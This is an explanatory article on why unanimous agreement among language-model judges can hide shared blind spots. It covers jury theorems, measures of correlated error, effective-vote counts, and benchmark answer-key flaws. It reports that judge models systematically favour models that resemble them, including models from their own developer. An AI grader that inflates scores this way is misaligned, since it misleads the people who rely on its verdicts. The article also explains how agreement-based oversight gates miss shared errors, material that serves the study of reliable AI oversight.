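# Unanimous agreement across language models as a marker of shared blind spots

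## Using agreement between models as a check

In automated verification by language models, an AI model checks work that a person would otherwise check. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. The same ability lets it read an answer written by a person or another model and judge whether the answer is correct, whether it is better than another, or whether to accept it.

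Much of this work is grading. In the benchmark *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests AI systems on designing software specifications, language models made all 39,698 decisions on whether a response met a criterion. Two human reviewers labelled 852 criteria to check how reliable the models were. Other models accept or reject factual claims, often without being given a source, and others review computer code. Models also help train new models. A judge model picks the better of two responses, and developers then train another model to produce responses like the one it picked. In *CompOrca* (2026), a judge model labelled training examples by whether the reply complied with the request.

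A model used as a checker also makes mistakes. It is useful because it can give so many verdicts, but for the same reason few people will read them. The common remedy is to ask more models and see whether they agree.

### Panels and their votes

A panel is a set of models that each answer the same question or judge the same item. In many panels, each model grades a finished answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested panels whose members instead solve the problem themselves, without seeing anyone else's work. The tests covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. Liu contrasts this design with self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question many times and the most frequent answer wins. Repeated samples from one model carry that model's systematic errors, so its habitual mistake can win the vote.

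The simplest way to use a panel of models is to take a majority vote. In *SLR-Eval*, the majority of nine model judgments matched the two human reviewers on 95.8% of the criteria where the reviewers agreed. This good result explains much of the method's appeal.

Many people read the size of the majority as a measure of confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, rates a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence, a 2–1 vote as medium and a three-way tie as low. Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber* (2026) describes a code-review tool that uses the same scale. It sends code to Claude, GPT and Gemini at once and puts the problems that all three flag at the top of the list, labeled "highest confidence". Among consumer products, Microsoft's Copilot research assistant has a Model Council mode that runs GPT and Claude models on the same question and summarizes where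 their reports agree and diverge, so that the user can choose between them "with higher confidence".

An operator can also use agreement to decide which answers need review. If every model on the panel gives the same answer, the operator accepts it automatically. If the vote is split, the operator sends the question to a person or to a slower and more expensive check. Developers who build training sets do something similar when they keep an example only if enough judges agree on it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes this kind of filtering as common.

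The gate, which sends only split votes to people, saves a great deal of labour. In *SLR-Eval*, all nine judgments coincided on about 86% of the decisions, so people would have had to read only the remaining 14% or so. But the gate misses any error that the whole panel shares. A shared error occurs when two or more models give the same wrong answer to the same question. When every model on the panel does so, the vote looks exactly like a correct unanimous one, and nobody reviews it. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) notes that a fact-checking system that escalates only on disagreement cannot, by construction, catch a false claim that every judge accepts. The gate is therefore only as reliable as unanimous agreement is as a sign of a correct answer.

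### Condorcet's reasoning

That inference has a precedent in a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

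People still use this argument to justify panels of language models, sometimes explicitly. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) gives it as the usual reason for combining several models' advice on whether to buy or sell a share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) traces the expectation that more judges always help to the same theorem.

A small example shows how strong the argument is when its premises hold. Suppose five independent judges answer a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand, and each judge is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A judge is then four times as likely to say yes when the truth is yes (0.8) as when it is no (0.2), so each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by four. Five yes votes raise the odds from even to 1,024 to 1 (4 to the fifth power), a probability of about 99.9%. Each no vote cancels one yes vote.

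| Vote | Odds that the majority is right | Probability | Share of questions with this vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 33% |
| 4–1 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 26% |

A 3–2 vote is no more reliable than the opinion of one judge. But on these figures, an operator who accepted only the unanimous answers of the same mediocre judges would be wrong about once in a thousand.

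This calculation depends on the judges being independent. The second judge's yes multiplies the odds by four only if, given the first judge's vote, it is four times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no. If the second judge is a copy of the first, its yes was already certain and leaves the odds unchanged. Five copies always agree, and their shared answer is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge alone.

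Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a little dependence makes unanimity much less reliable. Suppose the five judges vote independently on nine questions in ten, but on the tenth a shared influence gives them all the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time. Each judge still scores 80%, but unanimous answers are now right 94.9% of the time instead of 99.9%. The operator who expected one error in a thousand unanimous answers gets about one in twenty. Nearly all of those errors come from the questions where the judges did not vote independently.

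### Common causes and monoculture

Voters who never communicate can still be right and wrong together, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a mistake to think that keeping judges apart is enough to make their judgments independent. They may have seen the same misleading witness, learned the same method, or sat in the same overheated room. Errors that arise this way are called common-cause errors. For language models, possible common causes include overlapping training data and similar training methods, both of which remain when each model runs in its own session.

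Theorists have tried to repair Condorcet's premise of independent votes by taking the votes' common causes as given. Once the evidence and the background are fixed, the votes may well be independent. But the theorem then requires every voter to be right more often than not *in each particular set of circumstances*, including those where the evidence misleads and the voters will mostly be wrong. In those circumstances, a larger group is more likely to reach the wrong answer. A blind spot, meaning a kind of question on which a model errs without any sign of doubt, is one such circumstance, and it is shared when every model on the panel has it.

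The broader term for this condition is monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop variety, which one pathogen can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They modelled two firms hiring from one pool of candidates and proved that the firms can make worse hires overall when both adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own judgement and no unexpected shock occurs. The size of the harm depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in another model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

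A tool's accuracy for one user does not determine how well a group does when everyone in it uses that tool or a similar one. This observation about hiring also applies to verification, although two firms that want the same candidate are not judging the same answer.

### Who trusts agreement and who does not

*Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, applies the idea directly to groups of AI models. The institute lists "monoculture collapse" among six ways in which systems of several AI agents can fail, and warns that even models from different companies can form a monoculture. Adding more models to a group does not help catch a flaw that they all share. The institute advises people who oversee such systems to watch for unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or novel situations.

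Liu argues the opposite, that an answer can be trusted when a panel of models agrees on it unanimously, and that a problem should be escalated when the panel splits. The argument does not require the models to be perfectly independent. Models trained separately tend to make different mistakes, so they are more likely to agree on the correct answer than on any one wrong answer. Liu concedes that on some questions every model gives the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect, and reports that the share of such questions is close to zero in competition mathematics and higher in science.

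Part of this dispute depends on how many wrong answers a question allows. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer has many, so it would be surprising if two models that both got it wrong gave the same answer. An accept-or-reject verdict has only one wrong value, so any two judges that get it wrong must agree. Liu's panels solved problems from scratch, whereas judges that grade, check facts or label data often return two-valued verdicts. The success of agreement as a check in Liu's panels is therefore weak evidence that it works for these judges.

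The same practitioner sometimes gives conflicting advice about agreement between models. In *Why consensus is not verification*, an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, Engelland cautions executives that agreement between AI models often reflects shared blind spots, but near the end tells them that agreement among their AI advisors is a "green light".

### Three claims about full agreement

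Critics of consensus make three claims that differ considerably in strength, and it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The most modest claim is that full agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli calls unanimity "far less diagnostic than it appears", and Hossain and colleagues estimate that ten judges in full agreement provide about as much evidence as three and a half independent ones. Agreement is still useful evidence. In the example where a common cause intervened on one question in ten, the unanimous answer was right far more often than any single judge, but it was right 94.9% of the time rather than the 99.9% an operator might have promised.

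Another claim is that beyond a few models, further agreement adds almost no information. This can be measured by the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Five models supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, and all nine supplied only 2.18. The panel's agreement can still be well worth having, since the first two or three models may provide most of the benefit. The result helps in deciding whether a sixth model is worth paying for and how much weight to give a ninth model's agreement.

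The boldest claim is that full agreement should *lower* trust, an idea with a classic counterpart in the law of evidence. *Too good to be true* (2016) analyses identity parades, in which witnesses try to pick a culprit from a line of people, and shows that a long run of unanimous identifications can create doubt about guilt. Independent witnesses are fallible, so some of them should have picked someone else. If none did, the parade itself may have been biased towards the suspect. Adding more judges to the original five has the same effect. With twenty judges, and the same common cause on one question in ten, a unanimous answer is right only 82% of the time, because twenty independent judges would hardly ever all agree and most unanimous answers therefore result from the common cause.

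Unanimity might lower trust relative to a single model's answer or relative to a split vote. In the example, trust in a unanimous verdict never falls below trust in a single model's answer, however many judges join, because the common verdict is as good as one judge's opinion. It would fall below if the common verdict were worse than that, as it is when a panel has a shared blind spot. Trust in a unanimous verdict can fall below trust in a split vote more easily than one would expect. Even with five judges, a 4–1 vote in the example is right 98.5% of the time and a 5–0 vote 94.9%, because a dissenting vote proves that the common cause was not at work.

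But the example treats every question as equally hard, and real dissent often means the question is hard. *CompOrca* polled one judge model five times on each item and compared the results with human labels, so it tested self-consistency rather than agreement across a panel of models. Unanimous labels matched the human labels on 97.2% of items. When one or two of the five votes were for non-compliance, the majority label matched the human label on fewer than half of the items.

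## How often different models make the same mistake

A unanimous vote is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models on the panel often go wrong together. Researchers can measure how often this happens by checking many models' answers to the same benchmark questions against an answer key. Studies report that models agree on 60% of their joint mistakes, that nine judges count for about two independent votes, and that 67 models all fail on the same 5% of problems. These figures can all be true because each measures something different.

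An invented example makes the differences visible. Two models answer the same 100 questions, each with four options, and each model gets 70 right.

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 60 |
| Only model A right | 10 |
| Only model B right | 10 |
| Both wrong, same wrong answer | 16 |
| Both wrong, different wrong answers | 4 |

If the two models erred independently, both would be wrong on about 9 questions (30% of 30%). Here both are wrong on 20.

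### Agreement when both models are wrong

The most widely quoted measure is the number of questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer, divided by the number on which both were wrong. In the example, this is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The measure leaves out questions that either model got right because two good models agree on most questions simply by both being right, which would make them look similar even if their mistakes differed.

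Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Their 60% figure comes from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. Each question has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There the models agreed on 42.3% of their joint errors, against 12.7% by chance. The 42.3% is the more striking result because it is more than three times the chance level, while 60% is less than twice.

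Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. A few pairs made almost identical mistakes. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the benchmark's questions, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. An operator who put both on a panel would in effect count one model's opinion twice. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that connected the two models.

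The study used regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. Regression estimates how much each feature of a pair shifts its agreement rate while the other features stay fixed.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Two models of average accuracy, unrelated | 60% | 40% |
| Same developer | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | no data | +7.6 points |
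| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

On HELM, the accuracy of the two models mattered far more than who built them. A shared origin mattered more on Hugging Face, probably because many models on that leaderboard were adapted by individuals from a large developer's base model. The recorded features explained 61% of the variation between pairs on HELM and 34% on Hugging Face, so a good deal of the similarity between particular models has some other source.

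The same study also had 20 models score how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to the work that judges do than answering exam questions. The error was the gap between a model's score and a human's. The errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and sharing a company added only 0.02, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because the human scores are matters of opinion. Twenty models that differ from one human rater in the same direction might all be wrong, or they might share a defensible view of what makes a good candidate.

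Shared errors also distort grading. Suppose a judge model has no answer key and marks answers correct when they match its own. The judge is right on 80 questions out of 100. A weaker model, right on 60, matches the judge on 55 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so it scores 64, four too high. A stronger model, right on 90, matches the judge on 78 correct answers and 5 wrong ones. It scores 83, seven too low, because it loses marks on the questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models' answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

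### Chance-corrected similarity

Agreement on joint errors uses only a small part of the data when both models are accurate, since they miss few questions together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses every answer and then subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

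CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of questions that two independent models would both get right, plus the share on which they would give the same wrong answer. Models with accuracies *a* and *b* would both be right on *a* × *b* of the questions and both be wrong on (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). If each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options, they would choose the same one in 1 of every *n* − 1 cases when both are wrong, with *n* the number of options. For the two models in the example, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.52. They gave the same answer on 76 questions, 60 right and 16 wrong, so CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.50. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

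An older measure, error consistency, has the same form as CAPA but records only whether each model was right or wrong. It is 0.52 for these two models, and would still be 0.52 if they had given different wrong answers on all 20 of their joint failures, whereas CAPA would fall to 0.17. This difference matters to anyone who relies on agreement, because when both models are wrong, the question goes to a person only if their answers differ and split the vote.

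The full version of CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence. A model that gives one option 51% probability and another 49% is nearly the same as a model with those numbers reversed, though their top answers differ. Where these probabilities are available, observed agreement is the chance that two answers would match if one were drawn at random from each model's probabilities.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether better models are more alike. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Errors were clearly more similar among the more accurate models. Comparing only across developers rules out the possibility that the similarity came from one company releasing several versions of the same model. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which counts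 against difficulty as the main cause.

Kim and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their own measure. The two results are not fully independent, since both studies used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, but the pattern also appears on HELM, which includes models from most of the large commercial developers.

Judge models also gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, as measured by CAPA. Nine judges marked the free-text answers of 39 other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and its marks averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, because the judges were fairly capable and so resembled other capable models. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and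 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

### What counts as chance

Both of these chance levels assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any wrong option, but real models favor some options over others. Suppose two models, when wrong, each choose the first wrong option half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. They will give the same answer on 37.5% of the questions they both get wrong, instead of 33.3%, even if they share no misconceptions.

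*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) estimates how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance. It randomly reassigns each model's wrong letters among the questions both models missed, keeping the number of times each model gave each letter the same, and counts how often the two still match. The study compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, and its findings suggest that models from both companies share some confident errors. The sample is too small for firm conclusions. One comparison rested on 12 joint errors and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

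Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each question, they estimated how often two models would pick the same wrong answer by chance, using the wrong answers of all the other models. If 80% of those wrong answers are option B and 20% are option C, two drawn at random will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A pair whose wrong answers match at that rate on such questions is no more alike than any other pair.

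The right baseline depends on the purpose. A test of whether two particular models are unusually similar should subtract the effect of a popular wrong answer, since it influences every model. That effect should be left in when estimating how often a panel will be unanimously wrong. A wrong answer that every model gives because of the same influence is a common-cause error, and it makes the vote wrong whether or not the models are otherwise similar.

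### The effective number of votes

Percentages of this kind describe pairs. An operator with nine judges wants to know what the nine are worth together, and for that researchers usually start from the error correlation. It compares how often two models are both wrong with how often independent models would be:

error correlation = (rate of both wrong − *p* × *q*) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

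Here *p* and *q* are the two models' error rates. In the example, both rates are 0.3 and the models are wrong together on 20% of the questions, so the correlation is (0.20 − 0.09) ÷ 0.21 = 0.52. Like error consistency, the correlation doesn't depend on whether the models give the same wrong answer.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) rearranges the formula to calculate how often two models err together at a given correlation. Its example is a pair of models that check claims and may both accept the same false one. If one model wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, independent errors would let 0.5% of false claims past both. At worst, the other model shares all of the better model's errors and 5% get through, ten times as many. A correlation of 0.4 would let through about 3.1%. The correlation cannot reach 1 here, because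 models with different error rates cannot err on exactly the same claims. Its maximum is about 0.69, so a correlation of 0.4 is already more than halfway to the worst case.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that two models both accepted 13.3% of false claims. The average error correlation was a modest 0.25, and the 13.3% rate is high mainly because the individual models made many mistakes.

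The effective number of votes turns the average correlation between all pairs into a single figure for the panel:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average error correlation. The formula comes from survey sampling and rests on how much an average fluctuates. The average of *k* independent votes has a variance of *v* ÷ *k*, where *v* is the variance of one vote. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, because errors that occur together do not cancel out. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would fluctuate just as much. With *r* = 0 it equals *k*, and with *r* = 1 it is a single vote. The two models in the example are worth 2 ÷ 1.52, or about 1.3 votes.

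Kohli's nine judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators per pair. The judges' error rates ranged from 28% to 36%, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 across the 36 possible pairings. The formula therefore gives the panel 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

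By the same formula, the number of effective votes approaches 1 ÷ *r* as *k* grows, which here is about 2.6. A hundred more judges with the same average correlation would add less than half an effective vote. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the questions, and its best single member on 71.8%.

An error in this test means a departure from the human majority, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Some shared errors could therefore be reasonable minority views, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels left the figure between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Two other collections of sentence pairs gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test of choosing the better of two responses gave 1.99.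 For comparison, ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three collections of sentence pairs, though this estimate is rougher than the figures for the models because it treats annotators as interchangeable.

Newer judges' errors are no less correlated. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs. The three judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent ones. Five weaker open models were right on 66% of the same pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. This agrees with the earlier finding, from an exam and models more than a year older, that better models make more similar mistakes.

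The three strong judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Much of that ratio comes from the judges' high accuracy, because judges that err on 8% of questions would rarely err together by chance, and even a moderate correlation then produces a large ratio. With the same correlation, judges that erred on 30% of questions would err together only about 2.3 times as often as independent ones.

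The effective number of votes measures how much the votes repeat each other, not how accurate they are. When Hossain and colleagues combined six strong judges with the five weaker ones, the effective number was 3.83, compared with 1.41 for the three strong judges from different companies. Yet the majority of the eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, and the majority of the three on 93.3%. For the same reason, a panel with an effective number of 2.18 cannot simply be replaced by any two independent judges.

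### The all-wrong rate

An average over pairs also doesn't show how often the whole panel fails at once, which matters a great deal for unanimity. The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model got wrong. In the example of two models it is 20%. This rate limits what combining answers can achieve. A vote, or a program that picks the most suitable model for each question, must fail wherever all the models failed if it can only return an answer that one of them gave.

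Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many small open models. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics, all 67 models failed on 17 (5.2%), so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%.

Chen then asked whether the correlations between pairs of models would have predicted this. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden score on each problem and fails when the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in many variables, with correlations chosen to match how often each pair of models failed together. Under these assumptions, all 67 models would have failed together on about 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

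This is because how often pairs of models fail together does not determine how often three or more do. Chen proves this with an example involving four equally common kinds of question. Three models, A, B and C, could fail in either of the following patterns.

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

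In both patterns, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so the error correlation between any two models is 0. But all the models are wrong together on 0% of questions in pattern 1 and 25% in pattern 2, compared with 12.5% if their errors were fully independent. An operator who looked only at pairs would wrongly conclude that the errors were independent in both patterns.

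Real panels can resemble pattern 2 if every model gets the same few questions wrong. Suppose this happens on 5% of questions, and each model errs independently on 20% of the rest. Two models are then both wrong on 8.8% of all questions, and five models are all wrong on 5.03%. Adding more models leaves the rate at about 5%. Under the normal distribution behind the prediction, the all-wrong rate instead falls towards zero as the panel grows. If real panels do share such questions, the prediction should be accurate for small panels and increasingly too low for large ones. When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the observed rate matched a simplified version of the prediction for pairs and was about 2.5 times that prediction for the full set.

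The size of the gap is uncertain because it is based on only seventeen problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the all-wrong rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction is also easy to get wrong. Using the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers (0.53) instead of the correlation between hidden scores (0.78) would have predicted a rate of 0.16% and made the gap look like a factor of 32. Chen reports making this mistake in an earlier version.

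Some of the 17 failures may be due to errors in the grading or the answer key. A program graded the answers by matching them against the key, so a correct answer in an unexpected form could count as wrong, and an error in the key would look the same as a problem that every model got wrong. An earlier version of the grader misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. The best single model scored only 83.6%, perhaps partly because Chen left out models that reason at length before answering. The strongest systems of late 2026 may well have a lower all-wrong rate on these problems.

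### Why the form of the question matters

The all-wrong rate varied widely across Chen's tests, and most of the variation followed the form of the question.

| Test | Form of answer | Models | All wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | free response | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics | free response | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | working program | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
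| GPQA (graduate-level science) | multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% |
| GPQA, options removed | free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The two GPQA rows use the same questions, so the subject cannot explain the difference. Guessing explains much of it. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question has a one-in-four chance of being right. If 18 models guessed independently, the chance that all of them missed would be about 0.6%, and for 52 models it would be less than one in a million. When the options are removed, a lucky guess is very unlikely, and a model can no longer find the answer by recognising it or eliminating the others. Among the 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66% with the options to 51% without them.

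A rate near zero on a multiple-choice test is poor evidence that a panel has no shared blind spots, because one model's lucky guess can keep a question out of the count.

The comparison has flaws. The multiple-choice version had almost three times as many models, and each extra model adds a chance that at least one answers correctly. Free-text answers also need a judge, and Chen used a panel of five language models, which is itself open to shared errors. The result depends on how strictly the panel grades: all 18 models failed on 3 of the 79 questions when one judge's approval was enough to count an answer as correct, and on 19 when all five had to approve. Even the lenient count is above the multiple-choice result, though three questions are too few to be strong evidence. Another 51 questions dropped out because at least one model had no usable answer, and these were harder than average,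 so the true rate may be higher than 12.7%.

A short list of options doesn't always keep the rate near zero either. Kohli's nine judges chose among only three labels, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If they had erred independently at their actual error rates, the expected number of such questions would have been less than one. Guessing protects a panel from shared mistakes only when the guesses are scattered, and these judges tended to favor the same answers. In half of their mistakes on those 51 questions, the judges saw a contradiction where the annotators did not.

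### From all wrong to unanimously wrong

The unanimous-error rate is the share of questions on which every model gives the *same* wrong answer. A check based on agreement misses these errors. Because models can all be wrong but give different answers, the rate is the all-wrong rate multiplied by the share of all-wrong questions on which the wrong answers match. For the two models in the example, it is 20% × 80% = 16%.

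The two rates are equal when there are only two possible answers, as with judges that accept or reject. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about the features of 300 writing systems. All four models contradicted the reference answer on 172 items (5.7%).

Even with three labels, judges can all be wrong without agreeing. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 questions and correct on 290 of them, so they agreed on a wrong label on 29, a unanimous-error rate of 2.9%. On another 22 questions they were all wrong but split between the two wrong labels, which brings the all-wrong rate to 5.1%. A rule that sends split votes to a person would have caught those 22. The judges still agreed on 29 of the 51 all-wrong questions, far more often than chance would predict, since nine judges choosing at random between two wrong labels would all choose the same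 one about once in 256 times.

Free response probably widens the gap between how often all models fail and how often they all give the same wrong answer. Without answer options, it is easier for every model to fail, but the models can also give many different wrong answers. Chen counted the problems that all 67 models failed without checking whether their wrong answers matched, so the 5.2% on MATH-500 is only an upper limit for the unanimous-error rate there. If even one model gave a different wrong answer to a problem, the models were not unanimous on it.

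Different measures of shared error can give very different results for the same panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, although models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 87% figure by itself suggests that a panel would be nearly useless as a check, and the majority vote was in fact worse than the best single model, with 84.3% correct against 90.5%. But accepting only unanimous answers would have let through errors on at most 1.6% of all questions, compared with 15.7% for accepting every majority answer.

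## When all the models disagree with the answer key

All of these rates depend on the answer key, the list of answers that a benchmark's makers recorded as correct. The makers sometimes record a wrong answer. If every model then gives the right answer, the benchmark counts a unanimous error even though no model made a mistake. Some published shared errors are of this kind, and the only way to find out how many is to check the questions.

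### Twelve models against one key

EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a direct test by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions on academic subjects. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key's.

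| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| Key wrong, models right | 61 |
| Key wrong, no option fully correct | 1 |
| Key wrong, experts chose a third option | 1 |
| Unresolved | 6 |

One question was about how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and gross domestic product (GDP). According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer. The purchase raises consumption by as much as it lowers net exports, and American production doesn't change.

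With the original key, the unanimous-error rate is 69 out of 5,406, or 1.3%. After the corrections, between two and eight of the 69 are real errors, depending on how the unresolved cases are settled, so the rate is at most 0.15%.

The evidence for the wrong keys comes from two reviews. Human experts found 34 of them while re-annotating 5,700 MMLU questions for MMLU-Redux, a dataset introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). They worked before Yue and Vance's study, so the answers of its twelve models could not have influenced them. The other 29 came from a review of questions already in dispute, where a reviewer has some reason to expect a mistake in the key.

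Unanimous disagreement also misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and on 51 of these (60%) the models did not unanimously oppose the original key. Independent mistakes by individual models may explain much of this. If each of twelve independent models answered 93% of such questions correctly, all twelve would be right on only about 42%.

All twelve models may also have made the same mistake as the key on some of the 51 questions. The test would then count a shared error as a unanimous correct answer. If that happened on all 51, the true unanimous-error rate would be about 1.1%, almost as high as the uncorrected figure. The benchmark is public, so the models may have learned some wrong answers from the key.

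### Where flawed questions collect

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. All 37 missed the same 160 of its more than 12,000 questions. On one question, they all chose the same option that the key marked wrong, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. In all but one of these seven cases, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

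On the rest of the 160, the models' answers were more scattered. The share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly between 23%, about what random choice would produce, and nearly 100%. Bradley thinks flawed questions are exceptions and the key is usually right. If so, wrong keys explain the most extreme agreement in that test but few of the questions that every model missed.

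In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) found more clustering in medicine. They gave 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks to twelve models from six providers. All twelve missed 107 questions (3.5%), and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. The missed questions came mostly from two of the benchmarks, and many had visible defects. Some options in MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, contained garbled text. In PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract, the answers to several questions depended on whether a qualified finding counts as yes or maybe. All twelve models answered no when asked whether a standard disability scale *alone* is an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke, but the answer key said yes.

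Defects like these probably account for some of the errors in other medical tests. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), for example, between 13% and 22% of unanimous answers on three benchmarks differed from the key.

Flawed questions can also make every model fail without making the models agree. In VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) counts an official answer as disputed if three or fewer of them gave it. The official answer was disputed for 13% of all questions but for 53% of those that every model failed. For one picture, the official answer was "dissecting worm", which two people had given, while the models' answers included "examining specimen" and "looking". Because the human annotators disagreed with each other, a misconception that only the models share cannot explain the high rate of disputed answers.

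### Physics problems with faulty solutions

The largest corrections come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined questions from six benchmarks to determine why models' answers were not marked correct. They attributed 194 of 308 cases to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grader, and 19 to the model.

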